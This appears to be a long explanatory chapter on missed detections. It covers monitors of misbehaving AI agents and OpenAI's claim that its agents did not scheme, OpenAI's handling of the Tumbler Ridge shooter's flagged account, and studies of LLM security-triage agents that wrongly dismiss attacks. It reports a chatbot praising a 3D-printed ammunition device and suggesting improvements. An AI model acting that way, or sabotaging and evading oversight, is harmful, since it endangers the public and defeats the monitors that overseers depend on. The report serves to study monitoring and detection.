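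Suppose agents misbehave in 100 sessions. In 20 of them the agent does something conspicuous, such as deleting a colleague's files, and employees report all 20. In the other 80 the signs are in long logs that nobody reads. If the monitor catches all 20 reported cases and half of the others, it has caught everything employees reported, but its recall is only 60%. The company can tell from the 40 extra cases that the monitor detects some things employees miss, but it can't tell how many cases both missed.

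OpenAI also reported finding no sabotage or scheming by its agents. How far this can be trusted depends on the monitor's recall for those specific behaviours, and the employees' reports are little help in estimating that recall if employees encountered no such behaviour either.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed eight people. The victims were the attacker's mother and brother, at home, and five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. The attacker then died by suicide. OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, about eight months earlier.

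OpenAI already had a procedure for users who appear to be planning to harm others. As Gizmodo described it in 2025, the system flags their conversations, and a human reviewer can report them to law enforcement if the threat is imminent. The first stages of this procedure worked in June 2025, when OpenAI identified the mass shooting suspect's account for "furtherance of violent activities" and considered referring it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*.

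The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the user had described scenarios of gun violence and that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays this report, which relies on anonymous sources. OpenAI banned the user's account but decided against a referral, and contacted the RCMP only after the attack.

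OpenAI's threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that staff had not identified credible and imminent planning based on what they could see in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). She also cited the privacy of the many people who use ChatGPT responsibly. According to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026), OpenAI also argued that too many referrals can distress young people and their families, for instance if police turn up unannounced.

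This threshold depends heavily on the word "imminent". An attack that comes eight months after a conversation may not have been imminent at the time, so the reviewers could have applied the rule correctly and still failed to report a future killer. More accurate detection would not have fixed that, because the rule excluded people who might become violent later or who did not reveal a date.

Banning the account did not end the attacker's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system to recognise banned users who return, but the company discovered a second account only after the attacker's name became public. A ban may stop a particular misuse, but if the person returns unrecognised, reviewers see any later warning signs without the history that would make them alarming.

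### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary said that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria "several months ago", with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Reviewers can now refer a case even if the user has not discussed the target, the means and the timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under these criteria if it discovered the account today. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

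Global News asked OpenAI exactly when it had changed the criteria and received no answer. The date matters because the company may have loosened them before the attack. New criteria apply only to new alerts unless someone reviews the old ones, so if the change came first, reviewing cases that staff had closed under the old criteria could have led to a referral in time.

In March 2026, Solomon announced that OpenAI would also apply its new standards to earlier cases. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reported that an OpenAI spokesperson, when asked, did not specifically confirm this. In April, Solomon said that Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was preparing a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

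### The lawsuits

British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California on 21 September 2026. The province accuses them of negligence, supplying a defective product, and aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and argues that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. The courts have not ruled on these allegations.

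British Columbia alleges that the reviewers who read the chats found a credible risk and recommended a referral, but that OpenAI's leaders overruled them, as Tom's Hardware reports in *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*. The province bases this on reporting by The Wall Street Journal and on whistleblowers, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). If the allegation is true, the reviewers recognised the threat and the company failed to act on their warning, just as Target's staff in Minneapolis took no action on the warning from Bangalore. OpenAI says it considered a referral and decided the case did not meet its threshold, which leaves open what individual reviewers advised.

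The province also disputes the privacy argument. OpenAI already had the user's name, email address and approximate location, and its privacy policy in June 2025 allowed but did not require it to share personal data with authorities to protect the public.

In November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss 41 lawsuits over the attack. Its lawyers argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots, and that the company had no duty to alert the police. Some plaintiffs had compared OpenAI to a psychotherapist, who can have a legal duty to protect people a patient threatens. OpenAI rejected the comparison, according to *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026).

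OpenAI's lawyers also said that use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). This supports OpenAI's claim that staff had no sign of a specific plan, but it is a weaker defence of the old threshold, since OpenAI no longer expects users to name a target. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) summarises exchanges published by the magazine Mother Jones from the months before the attack, in which the chatbot praised an ammunition device the attacker had 3D-printed and later suggested improvements.

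More of the evidence should soon be public. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 a federal judge ordered the release of the chat logs, which OpenAI had fought to keep sealed, with narrow redactions for material such as advice on making weapons. Outside experts could then compare the June 2025 conversations with both versions of the threshold, although, unlike the reviewers, they will know about the shooting that followed.

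### What a lower threshold costs

A lower threshold would also send more innocent people to the police. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, points to earlier systems that wrongly flagged people. Automated reporting of child abuse images has flagged parents who photographed their child in the bath, and no-fly lists have barred innocent travellers who then struggled to get their names removed. Any system that screens for violent intent needs a threshold that separates role-play and fantasy from a serious plan.

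The size of the problem depends on the base rate. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 accounts a year that a detector has flagged for violence, and five belong to people who will go on to attack someone. (All the numbers in this example are invented, since nobody has published the real ones.) With a strict threshold, the reviewers refer two of the five future attackers to the police, along with 0.5% of everyone else, or about 50 people. With a looser threshold, they refer four of the five and 5% of everyone else, or about 500 people. The looser threshold catches two more attackers, but it also refers about 450 more people who would not have attacked anyone, and precision drops from about 4% to less than 1%.

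Whether that is a good trade depends largely on what the police do next. If police send armed officers to the door after every referral, 450 mistakes are a serious harm, and some visits could go badly. If an officer first checks the name against existing records, most mistakes would do little harm. The check could also add information the company lacks. In Tumbler Ridge, police had already visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns, so a referral would have reached people who knew part of the history. But those visits had not prevented the attack, and it is uncertain what one more report would have changed.

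Lowering the threshold also moves part of the triage from the company to the police, who then have to sort through mostly harmless alerts themselves. To give a sense of the volume for another kind of report, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. Threats of violence are harder to sort than images that match a known file, because the same words can come from a novelist, a frightened student or someone with a gun.

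For now, companies largely choose the threshold for escalation themselves. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, objects that restricting access to chatbots would still leave companies without a rule for what to do when their systems detect alarming behaviour. CIPPIC also describes reported talks between Solomon and Altman about having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police should be told.

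## Why language-model agents dismiss real attacks

It is hard to measure how often a triage agent dismisses real threats in live traffic, because most alerts have no confirmed verdict. Researchers can instead replay a recorded attack, since they know which alerts it caused.

In October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues published ALERT-BENCH, a test of this kind. They fed four days of recorded logs from a company network, in order, into Wazuh, an open-source log system whose rules raised alerts as they would in a live SOC. The agent starts with only one alert. It can search for related alerts, for an address or user name, or for unusual patterns, and must then escalate or dismiss the alert. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 came from an attack and 1,022 from harmless activity.

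The researchers compared five common ways of organising a model's reasoning. All five used the same search tools and the same model, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

| Approach | How it works | Attack alerts missed (of 225) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates and decides, then criticises and revises its decision | 115 (51.1%) |
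| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each in light of the last result | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54.2%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates and decides, then writes and answers checking questions and revises | 158 (70.2%) |

(The figures for Self-Refine and ReAct follow from other totals in the paper.)

The simplest approach missed the fewest attacks and used the fewest tokens, about 5,000 per alert against 33,000 for Chain-of-Verification. Its F1 score implies that it escalated only one harmless alert, so it dismissed alerts far too readily. The approaches often missed different attacks, which suggests that many misses came from how an agent investigated rather than from the alert itself.

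### Searches that find nothing

The researchers analysed the records of all 6,235 investigations. When none of ReAct's searches returned anything, it dismissed 69 of 70 attack alerts (98.6%). When at least one search returned a record, it dismissed 47 of 155 (30.3%). Three other approaches dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts after finding nothing, and Direct-Prompt dismissed 80%.

An empty result means only that nothing matched that search. In a second recorded scenario, an attacker tried a long list of web addresses on a server to see which existed. The agent searched only for the address named in its alert. The attacker had tried that address just once, so the search returned only the original alert, which the agent then dismissed. A search for the machine making the requests would probably have revealed the other requests.

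Dismissing an alert after an empty search was usually correct in this test, but only because most alerts were harmless. Across the five approaches, agents that had found nothing dismissed 937 harmless alerts and 211 attack alerts. Attacks made up 18% of these dismissals, the same as their share of the whole sample, so finding nothing was no evidence that an alert was harmless.

Extra searching did not solve the problem. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. On the 120 attack alerts for which both ReAct and Direct-Prompt found records, the two made similar decisions, with ReAct escalating 79 and Direct-Prompt 85. ReAct did worse overall largely because it more often found no records.

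These comparisons do not prove that empty searches cause dismissals, since attacks that leave few records may also be harder to recognise. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) provides better causal evidence from another task, web search. It removed the documents that supported the right answer from agents' search results, and every model did worse than when it answered from memory without searching. A fruitless search can therefore lead an agent to give a wrong answer when it would otherwise have given the right one.

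Preventing all 211 dismissals that followed empty searches would eliminate only about a third of the 602 misses. In the rest, the agent had found at least some records and still dismissed the attack.

### Self-review without new evidence

When Self-Refine reviewed its own work, it corrected 16 wrong decisions and turned 79 right ones into errors. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and turned 132 right ones into errors.

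Both kinds of self-review made triage worse, but only Chain-of-Verification caused many more missed attacks, reducing the number caught from 121 to 67. Self-Refine mostly created false alarms, raising the number of harmless alerts escalated from 8 to 65, while the number of attacks caught fell only slightly, from 116 to 110.

In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the review found no new record. The model was rereading the same evidence, with its earlier reasoning still in context, and had little basis for telling a right decision from a wrong one.

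Self-review can work better on other tasks. Zhang (2026) studied 29 openly available models in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 25.5 percentage points higher on school mathematics problems after revising its answers, although it also made 19.1% of its initially correct answers wrong. Mathematics probably suits self-review better because a model can check a sum by doing it again, whereas checking whether someone stole a password usually takes more evidence.

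### Dismissal on thin evidence

A dismissed alert may never get a second look, so an agent should investigate more before dismissing than before escalating, but none of the five approaches did. The number of searches before the two decisions differed by at most 25%, and four approaches found fewer records before dismissing. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. This pattern partly repeats the finding about empty searches, because agents that find little tend to dismiss. It also reflects the lack of a rule, in all five designs, for how much an agent must check before it closes an alert.

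Training can make a model still readier to dismiss. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained a small triage model by reinforcement learning, in which a model earns points for good decisions. Closing a false alarm earned 1 point and sending it for review earned nothing. Closing an attack cost 1 point and sending it for review earned half a point. If an alert has a probability p of being an attack, the expected scores are:

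- closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p
- sending for review: 0.5p

Closing an alert has the higher expected score whenever the chance of an attack is below 40%. A model that put the chance at 35% would do best to close the alert, which no SOC would want. If missing an attack were 100 times as bad as a wasted review, the break-even point would be about 1%.

Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts of types it had not seen. After training, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them across six separate runs. Canale considers the scoring a plausible cause but could not test that directly. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times larger gave mixed results.

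### How AIDA works

Tsegai and colleagues designed an alternative called AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to address the weaknesses they had found. It has four parts:

1. **The Strategist** chooses what to search for, with up to five searches in a round. It must then commit to a verdict and cite the records that support it.
2. **The Executor** runs the searches. It is an ordinary program, and it labels each result as records found, nothing found or search failed, so that a failed search does not look like an empty one.
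3. **The Adversary** receives the verdict and the records but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for records that contradict the verdict, or names missing evidence that could change it.
4. **The Judge** weighs the verdict and the challenge against the records. It either decides the case or orders another round and specifies what to look for. It must decide by the third round.

Everything goes into a shared evidence ledger. The agents can add entries but cannot change earlier ones, so the Judge can see the evidence for each claim.

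AIDA also sets a stricter standard for dismissal. The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert, but to dismiss one it needs either evidence that positively explains the activity as harmless or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert. The agents are told that missing an attack is far worse than escalating a harmless alert, and that finding no related events is not enough to show that an alert is harmless.

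The paper works through an alert about a successful login to an employee's mail account. The Strategist found seven logins to the account from one internal address within three minutes. It decided with 95% confidence that this was an attack, because a person would not log in so often but a script might. The Adversary objected that the ledger contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and that a mail program that keeps reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge agreed and correctly dismissed the alert as harmless.

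The dismissal was correct, but nobody had confirmed that a mail program was responsible. An intruder with a stolen password, working from an infected office computer, could produce the same seven logins. The Judge relied on the login history being complete enough, which the model decides on its own. Its instructions also allow dismissal when the alert itself contains no sign of attack tools, scanning or abnormal behaviour, and a login with a stolen password could easily meet that test.

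### What reduced the misses

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with between 8.5% and 14.0% for the other approaches. The extra alerts were almost all real attacks, since AIDA escalated 218 attack alerts and about 12 harmless ones. It also ran more searches before dismissing an alert (4.8 on average) than before escalating one (2.3).

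It took 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.11 per alert, roughly the same as Chain-of-Verification, while the cheapest approach cost $0.016. At the 10,000 alerts a day in the earlier example, it would cost about $1,100 a day, compared with $160 for the cheapest approach.

To find out which roles mattered, the researchers removed them in turn and ran each version on 300 of the alerts, including 54 attack alerts. Every version kept the Executor and the ledger. The counts below are calculated from the paper's precision and recall.

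| Roles used | Who decides | Attack alerts missed (of 54) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | Strategist | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | Judge | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

Removing the Judge lowered the F1 score from 0.952 to 0.895, a statistically significant drop. Removing the Adversary lowered it only to 0.946, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and cut token use by more than half. So the experiment does not show that the Adversary contributes anything by itself.

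The Strategist working alone missed no more attacks than the full system. In the main test, too, the Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's 1,247 verdicts, and all 31 were harmless alerts that the Strategist had marked for escalation. The Judge never reversed the dismissal of a real attack or ordered a second round. The debate between agents reduced false alarms, but the large drop in missed attacks had already happened by the time the Strategist gave its verdict.

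The most likely remaining explanations are the Strategist's instructions and the way the Executor presents results. The instructions direct the Strategist to try different searches when the first ones find nothing, and to treat dismissal as the riskier choice. The paper reports no test of any of the five earlier approaches with the same instructions, so we can't tell how much they contributed. If they were the main cause, a SOC could get most of the protection from one well-instructed agent using less than a fifth of the full system's tokens.

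### How far the result carries

The researchers refined AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recorded scenario, and some of the advice suits that scenario well. One piece of advice is that the alert itself is often the only sign of scanning and other reconnaissance, in which an attacker probes a system for weaknesses. In the test, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from reconnaissance against a web server.

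The attack alerts were also unusually easy to separate from the harmless ones. Two web-server rules raised 220 of the attack alerts and none of the harmless ones in the sample. A filter that escalated only alerts from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts, two fewer than AIDA, and raised no false alarms. Such a filter would do badly elsewhere, because web errors often have innocent causes. But its success here means that AIDA's score is weak evidence of how well it would detect attacks that closely resemble normal work.

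AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that came from later or different stages of the attack: all three from scanning for network services, and one of the two in which the attacker gained higher privileges. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate. The sample also contained 433 successful mail logins, all harmless, so the test could not show whether AIDA would recognise a login with a stolen password. Three of AIDA's seven misses were practically unavoidable from the alert alone, because their log lines differed from harmless ones only in the time and a process number.

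The second scenario had a wider range of attacks, including password cracking and data theft. AIDA missed one of the 20 attack alerts, the one about the web address, and escalated two of the 317 harmless ones. These results are encouraging, but the logs belong to the same family of datasets and 20 attack alerts is a small sample.

AIDA's 95% precision would also fall where attacks are rarer. AIDA escalated about 1.2% of harmless alerts. At the same error rates, analysts in the example with 10,000 alerts a day and ten real threats would receive nearly all ten threats and about 117 harmless alerts, a precision of about 8%.

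The number of attack alerts AIDA missed varied widely with the model it used. On the 300-alert sample, which included 54 attack alerts, it missed four with GPT-4.1 and four with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model. It missed 21 with GPT-OSS 120B, a much larger one, and 49 with Llama 3.1 8B. With Gemma4 31B it missed none but escalated 31 harmless alerts. An organisation that changes the model behind a triage agent would therefore have to measure its misses again, even if the instructions stay the same.

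### Why other tests give lower miss rates

In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) at Amazon Web Services tested their own agent on 794 cases, of which 475 were real attacks and 319 were harmless. The agent missed only 14 of the real attacks, or 2.9%. The researchers started from 129 anonymised patterns in past security cases, carried out attacks in controlled cloud accounts, and had the agent investigate the resulting logs.

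The figure is close to AIDA's 3.1% and far below the 40.4% for the best earlier approach, but the tests measure different things. Each case in SIR-Bench is a whole incident involving a series of actions, such as stealing a key, changing roles and copying a file store. In ALERT-BENCH, the agent often starts with one failed web request.

SIR-Bench also largely excludes the kind of case on which the ALERT-BENCH agents did worst. Engineers rejected about 15% of the variations that language models generated from the original cases, some because the attack left too little evidence. The harmless cases also contained clear evidence of a legitimate purpose. An agent that searches competently will therefore usually find something that helps it decide.

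The agent also escalated much more readily. It raised false alarms on 85 of the 319 harmless cases, or 27%, against about 1% for AIDA. Any agent can miss fewer attacks if it escalates more. In the example with 10,000 alerts a day, analysts would receive about 2,700 harmless alerts at a 27% false-alarm rate. The count of 85 is uncertain because the paper's results for each type of attack add up to about 100 false alarms.

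Begimher and colleagues say that experienced analysts typically detect 85–90% of real incidents, which would make the agent better than people. But they took that range from general operational data and did not give analysts the same 794 cases.

Miss rates were also low when researchers gave the agent the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) supplied each alert with the recorded network traffic behind it. On a set with 50 attack alerts, Claude 4.5 Sonnet missed none and GPT-5 missed two. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, missed only seven, but it misclassified 18 of 50 harmless alerts as attacks. On a second set, each of the four models tested missed one of five attack alerts. The results fit the idea that finding the right evidence is a large part of the difficulty, but the models and alerts differ from those in ALERT-BENCH.

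Some tests of investigation skill don't measure how often agents miss real attacks. In *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at a security company, agents recovered 82–88% of the suspicious addresses and domains connected with an attack. But every alert came from a real attack, and the agents' task was to find its traces, so they never had to decide whether to dismiss an alert.

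### A newer model and a fixed limit on dismissal

A newer model can still dismiss real attacks when it is shown evidence of them. Canale simulated the network of a large technology company and gave Google's Gemini 4 each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it. The model cut false alarms from about 33 a day to 3, but it also closed 21 of the 59 alerts in which it was shown part of an attack. Of the 39 attacks that earlier detectors had found, 12 were left with no open alert. When Gemini 4 could run its own searches, it still closed 18 of 46 such alerts.

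This result is much worse than the one in the test by Jajodia and colleagues, even though the model is newer. The simulated attacks included stolen sessions and staff misusing their access. The harmless activity included emergencies and product launches that looked similar, and evidence helps less when it fits both an attack and a harmless explanation.

Canale then added a fixed program that limits which alerts a model may dismiss. Any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more goes to an analyst, and the model can close the others only if its stated confidence is at least 90%. In a test with a smaller Gemini model, the program cut the number of attack alerts the model closed from 31 to 17 but added about five false alarms a day.

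A confidence limit works only if the model's stated confidence varies with how likely it is to be right. The small models that Canale trained gave a confidence of 0.9 for every alert, so the limit blocked nothing. Elastic's pipeline also relies on the agent's own confidence rating, so it would have the same weakness if that rating were uninformative.

In the first three simulations of a complete system with better detectors and the same limits, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts whatever Gemini 4 decided. The other 25 depended on the model, which lost none of them, though it lost four attacks in three new simulations. The limits were not the main reason for this improvement. Gemini 4 still closed 109 alerts containing evidence of an attack in the first three simulations, but each of those attacks had set off at least one other alert that stayed open. An attack that sets off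 only one alert would not have that protection.

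## How misses add up across several filters

In Canale's first test of Gemini 4, the detectors missed nearly half of the simulated attacks, so the model never saw alerts for them. The detectors found 39 attacks (53%). The model then closed every alert for 12 of those, leaving 27 (69%) for analysts to find. Canale reports that overall recall fell from 53% to between 30% and 37% across variants of the test. The upper figure is the product of the rates for the two stages, 0.53 × 0.69 = 0.37.

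### When every stage may dismiss

The same multiplication works for a chain of any length in which each stage can dismiss an alert:

overall recall = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

Here R₁ is the share of real threats that stage 1 passes on, R₂ is the share of those that stage 2 passes on, and so on. If each stage has 95% recall, three stages in a row together catch 85.7% of threats, and five catch 77.4%. In the earlier example with ten real threats a day, one such stage misses about 180 a year, and three in a row miss about 520.

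Long chains are tempting because false-positive rates multiply too, so each added stage lets fewer harmless alerts through. If each of three stages wrongly passes 5% of the harmless alerts it receives, only about one of the 9,990 daily harmless alerts gets through all three.

Small losses also add up within a stage. Elastic's workflow has 16 queries that can close an alert. If each query wrongly closed 0.5% of the real threats it checked (a hypothetical rate), together they would miss 7.7% of real threats.

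The formula is exact only if each stage's recall is measured on the threats that reached it. Testing a stage on its own gives a different recall if the earlier stages have already removed the hardest cases.

### When any detector may escalate

Suppose instead that two detectors examine the same activity and either can escalate it. A threat is lost only if both miss it, so if their errors are independent, their miss rates multiply. With 80% recall each, they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of threats and catch 96%. But either can also raise a false alarm. With false-positive rates of 5% each, the combined rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%, and analysts receive about 974 harmless alerts a day instead of 500.

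When detectors run one after another, which formula applies depends on whether the later detector can overturn the earlier one's escalations or its dismissals. *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* (2020) describes some chains in which the later detector examines only what the earlier one called suspicious, which cuts false alarms. In others, it examines only what the earlier one called normal, which catches more attacks.

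### What correlation does to both formulas

Suppose filter A catches a share a of real threats and filter B catches a share b. If their errors are independent, both catch a × b of the threats. If they tend to catch the same ones, the overlap is larger by some amount c, the covariance. Then:

- recall if both must escalate = ab + c
- recall if either may escalate = a + b − (ab + c) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) − c

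The second formula subtracts the overlap because a + b counts it twice. The same formulas give the false-positive rates, with a separate covariance for harmless alerts. For two filters with 80% recall and 5% false-positive rates, the results are:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, either may escalate | 96% | 88% | 80% |
| Recall, both must escalate | 64% | 72% | 80% |
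| False-positive rate, either may escalate | 9.75% | 7.4% | 5% |
| False-positive rate, both must escalate | 0.25% | 2.6% | 5% |

Correlated errors reduce the benefit of a second detector that can escalate on its own. In a chain where each filter can dismiss an alert, they raise recall because the filters miss the same threats instead of different ones, but the second filter also removes fewer harmless alerts.

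At a correlation of 0.5, filter B catches 90% of the threats that A caught but only 40% of those that A missed. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes this pattern for medical tests. The 40% is the relevant figure for a SOC that buys B to catch A's misses, and it cannot be worked out from B's overall recall of 80% alone.

*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) reports on a stool test that was positive for nine of ten patients with bowel cancer. If a repeat test had made independent errors, the two together should have caught 99% of cancers. But the repeat also missed the tenth patient, so recall stayed at 90%, while 48 more people without cancer tested positive. Ten cancers are too few to measure recall precisely, but they do show that repeating a test need not give an independent result.

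### Why filters miss the same threats

Filters that search the same logs share any gaps in them. If a laptop stopped sending records before an attack, every agent that searches the logs for the laptop's activity during the attack will find nothing. Agents built on the same model may also misread the same evidence, and agents built on different models may make similar mistakes if the models were trained on similar data.

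Agents in a chain can also repeat an earlier agent's mistake. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), models that received another agent's wrong answer sometimes cited the correct evidence but still adopted the wrong answer. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tracked false figures through a chain of agents writing financial analysis, in which each agent saw only the previous one's text. Adding a final check reduced the share of early errors that remained at the end only from 60.7% to 58.4%, because the intermediate agents had removed the details needed to check the original claim.

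Elastic's final reviewer is better placed because it can read the evidence in the case file. But it also sees the initial agent's verdict, so its errors are unlikely to be independent of that agent's.

### The overlap in ALERT-BENCH

The recorded-attack test ALERT-BENCH makes it possible to measure the overlap, because five agent designs investigated the same 225 attack alerts. If their errors were independent, the five miss rates would multiply, and the number missed by all five would be

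225 × 0.404 × 0.511 × 0.516 × 0.542 × 0.702 ≈ 9

Tsegai and colleagues found 26. The same calculation for alerts that all five caught gives about 4, against an actual 32.

| Attack alerts (of 225) | Expected if independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by all five designs | 9 | 26 |
| Caught by all five | 4 | 32 |
| Caught by at least one | 216 | 199 |

The designs tended to succeed and fail on the same alerts, as expected, since they shared a model and a set of search tools. Some attacks were also harder than others. Scans for weaknesses in WordPress, a website publishing system, produced 94 of the attack alerts but 20 of the 26 that every design missed.

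Still, the designs often missed different alerts. The best design missed 91, but the other four together caught 65 of them. The five combined reached 88.4% recall, compared with 59.6% for the best one alone.

AIDA escalated 23 of the 26 alerts using the same model and search tools, so most of them were within the model's ability. Three attack alerts had log lines practically identical to harmless ones, and only two of those were among the 26. When several agents dismiss a threat, they may therefore all have investigated it badly.

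### Whether different language models make the same mistakes

Using models from different companies can make errors more independent, but the models still share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

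These results only partly apply to triage. An alert has just two possible verdicts, so two agents that are both wrong about it always give the same verdict. A more useful measure is how often both are wrong about the same alert.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured joint failure of this kind for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair predicted only 2.3%. The count is small, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but the gap has a simple explanation: some problems defeat every model. If that happens with probability p, and each of n models otherwise fails independently with probability q, then

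chance that all fail = p + (1 − p) × qⁿ

Suppose 5% of attacks leave no trace in the logs, and each agent independently misses 20% of the others. Two agents together miss 8.8% of attacks. Five miss just over 5%, and a hundred more would make almost no difference. Because of cases like this, a SOC has to work out the combined recall of five agents by counting the known attacks that all five missed, not by comparing the agents in pairs.

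Models also share failures when they write code. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, then had groups of five programs vote on each output. Voting delivered 44% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, and only 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt style made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, which is discouraging for triage because attacks are unusual too.

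Voting can help even when programs share errors. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a well-known 1986 experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected if they had failed independently. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, and majority votes among three programs cut that to 131. But more than half of the 387 came from one very poor program, which two better programs could outvote. The worst group of three still failed on 419 inputs because at least two of its members were wrong on each.

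Majority voting can also discard the right answer. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A majority vote among triage agents would similarly dismiss an attack that only one agent recognised.

There is less evidence from security work. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, tested five leading models on security logs and found that they often reported harmless activity as an attack. The models' explanations suggest that unusual names of files and other system objects, and large volumes of activity, easily triggered these false alarms. If different models react to the same things, their false alarms will tend to coincide, and requiring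 two models to agree will remove fewer of them than if their errors were independent.

### Which differences help, and what they cost

Giving filters different evidence probably does the most to help them catch each other's misses. The ALERT-BENCH designs shared a model but ran different searches, and each caught many attacks that the others missed. Nogueira and colleagues varied the coding prompts, but this gave the models no new information, which may be why it made so little difference. Rerunning an agent didn't help in ALERT-BENCH either. A majority vote over three runs of the ReAct design missed slightly more attacks than a single run.

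A separate data source can help even more. At the Illinois centre, users and other tools caught four attacks that triggered no relevant alert in the network-monitoring tool. Another agent reading that tool's alerts could not have caught them.

Combining different models helps if they are about equally accurate. In one of Chen's tests, combining three different models of similar accuracy beat combining three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 percentage points. When Chen combined models without matching their accuracy, a majority vote among three scored 10 points below the best of them alone on hard questions, because the weaker models outvoted the strong one. If any single model can escalate an alert, weak models cannot outvote a strong one, but all their false alarms reach the analysts.

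Those false alarms can be expensive. The ALERT-BENCH results allow a direct comparison:

| Who may escalate | Attack alerts caught (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt, the best of the five designs | 134 | about 1 |
| Any of the five designs | 199 | 143 |
| AIDA | 218 | about 12 |

At the same rates, in the example with 10,000 alerts and ten real threats a day, letting any of the five agents escalate an alert would catch about three more threats a day than Direct-Prompt alone. It would also send analysts about 1,400 harmless alerts a day instead of ten. At ten minutes each, the extra alerts would fill 29 eight-hour shifts a day, or roughly ten for each additional threat caught. AIDA caught more attacks with far fewer false alarms, although its developers had refined its instructions on alerts from the same scenario. Improving how one agent investigates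 may therefore be a better use of money than adding four agents with the same weaknesses.

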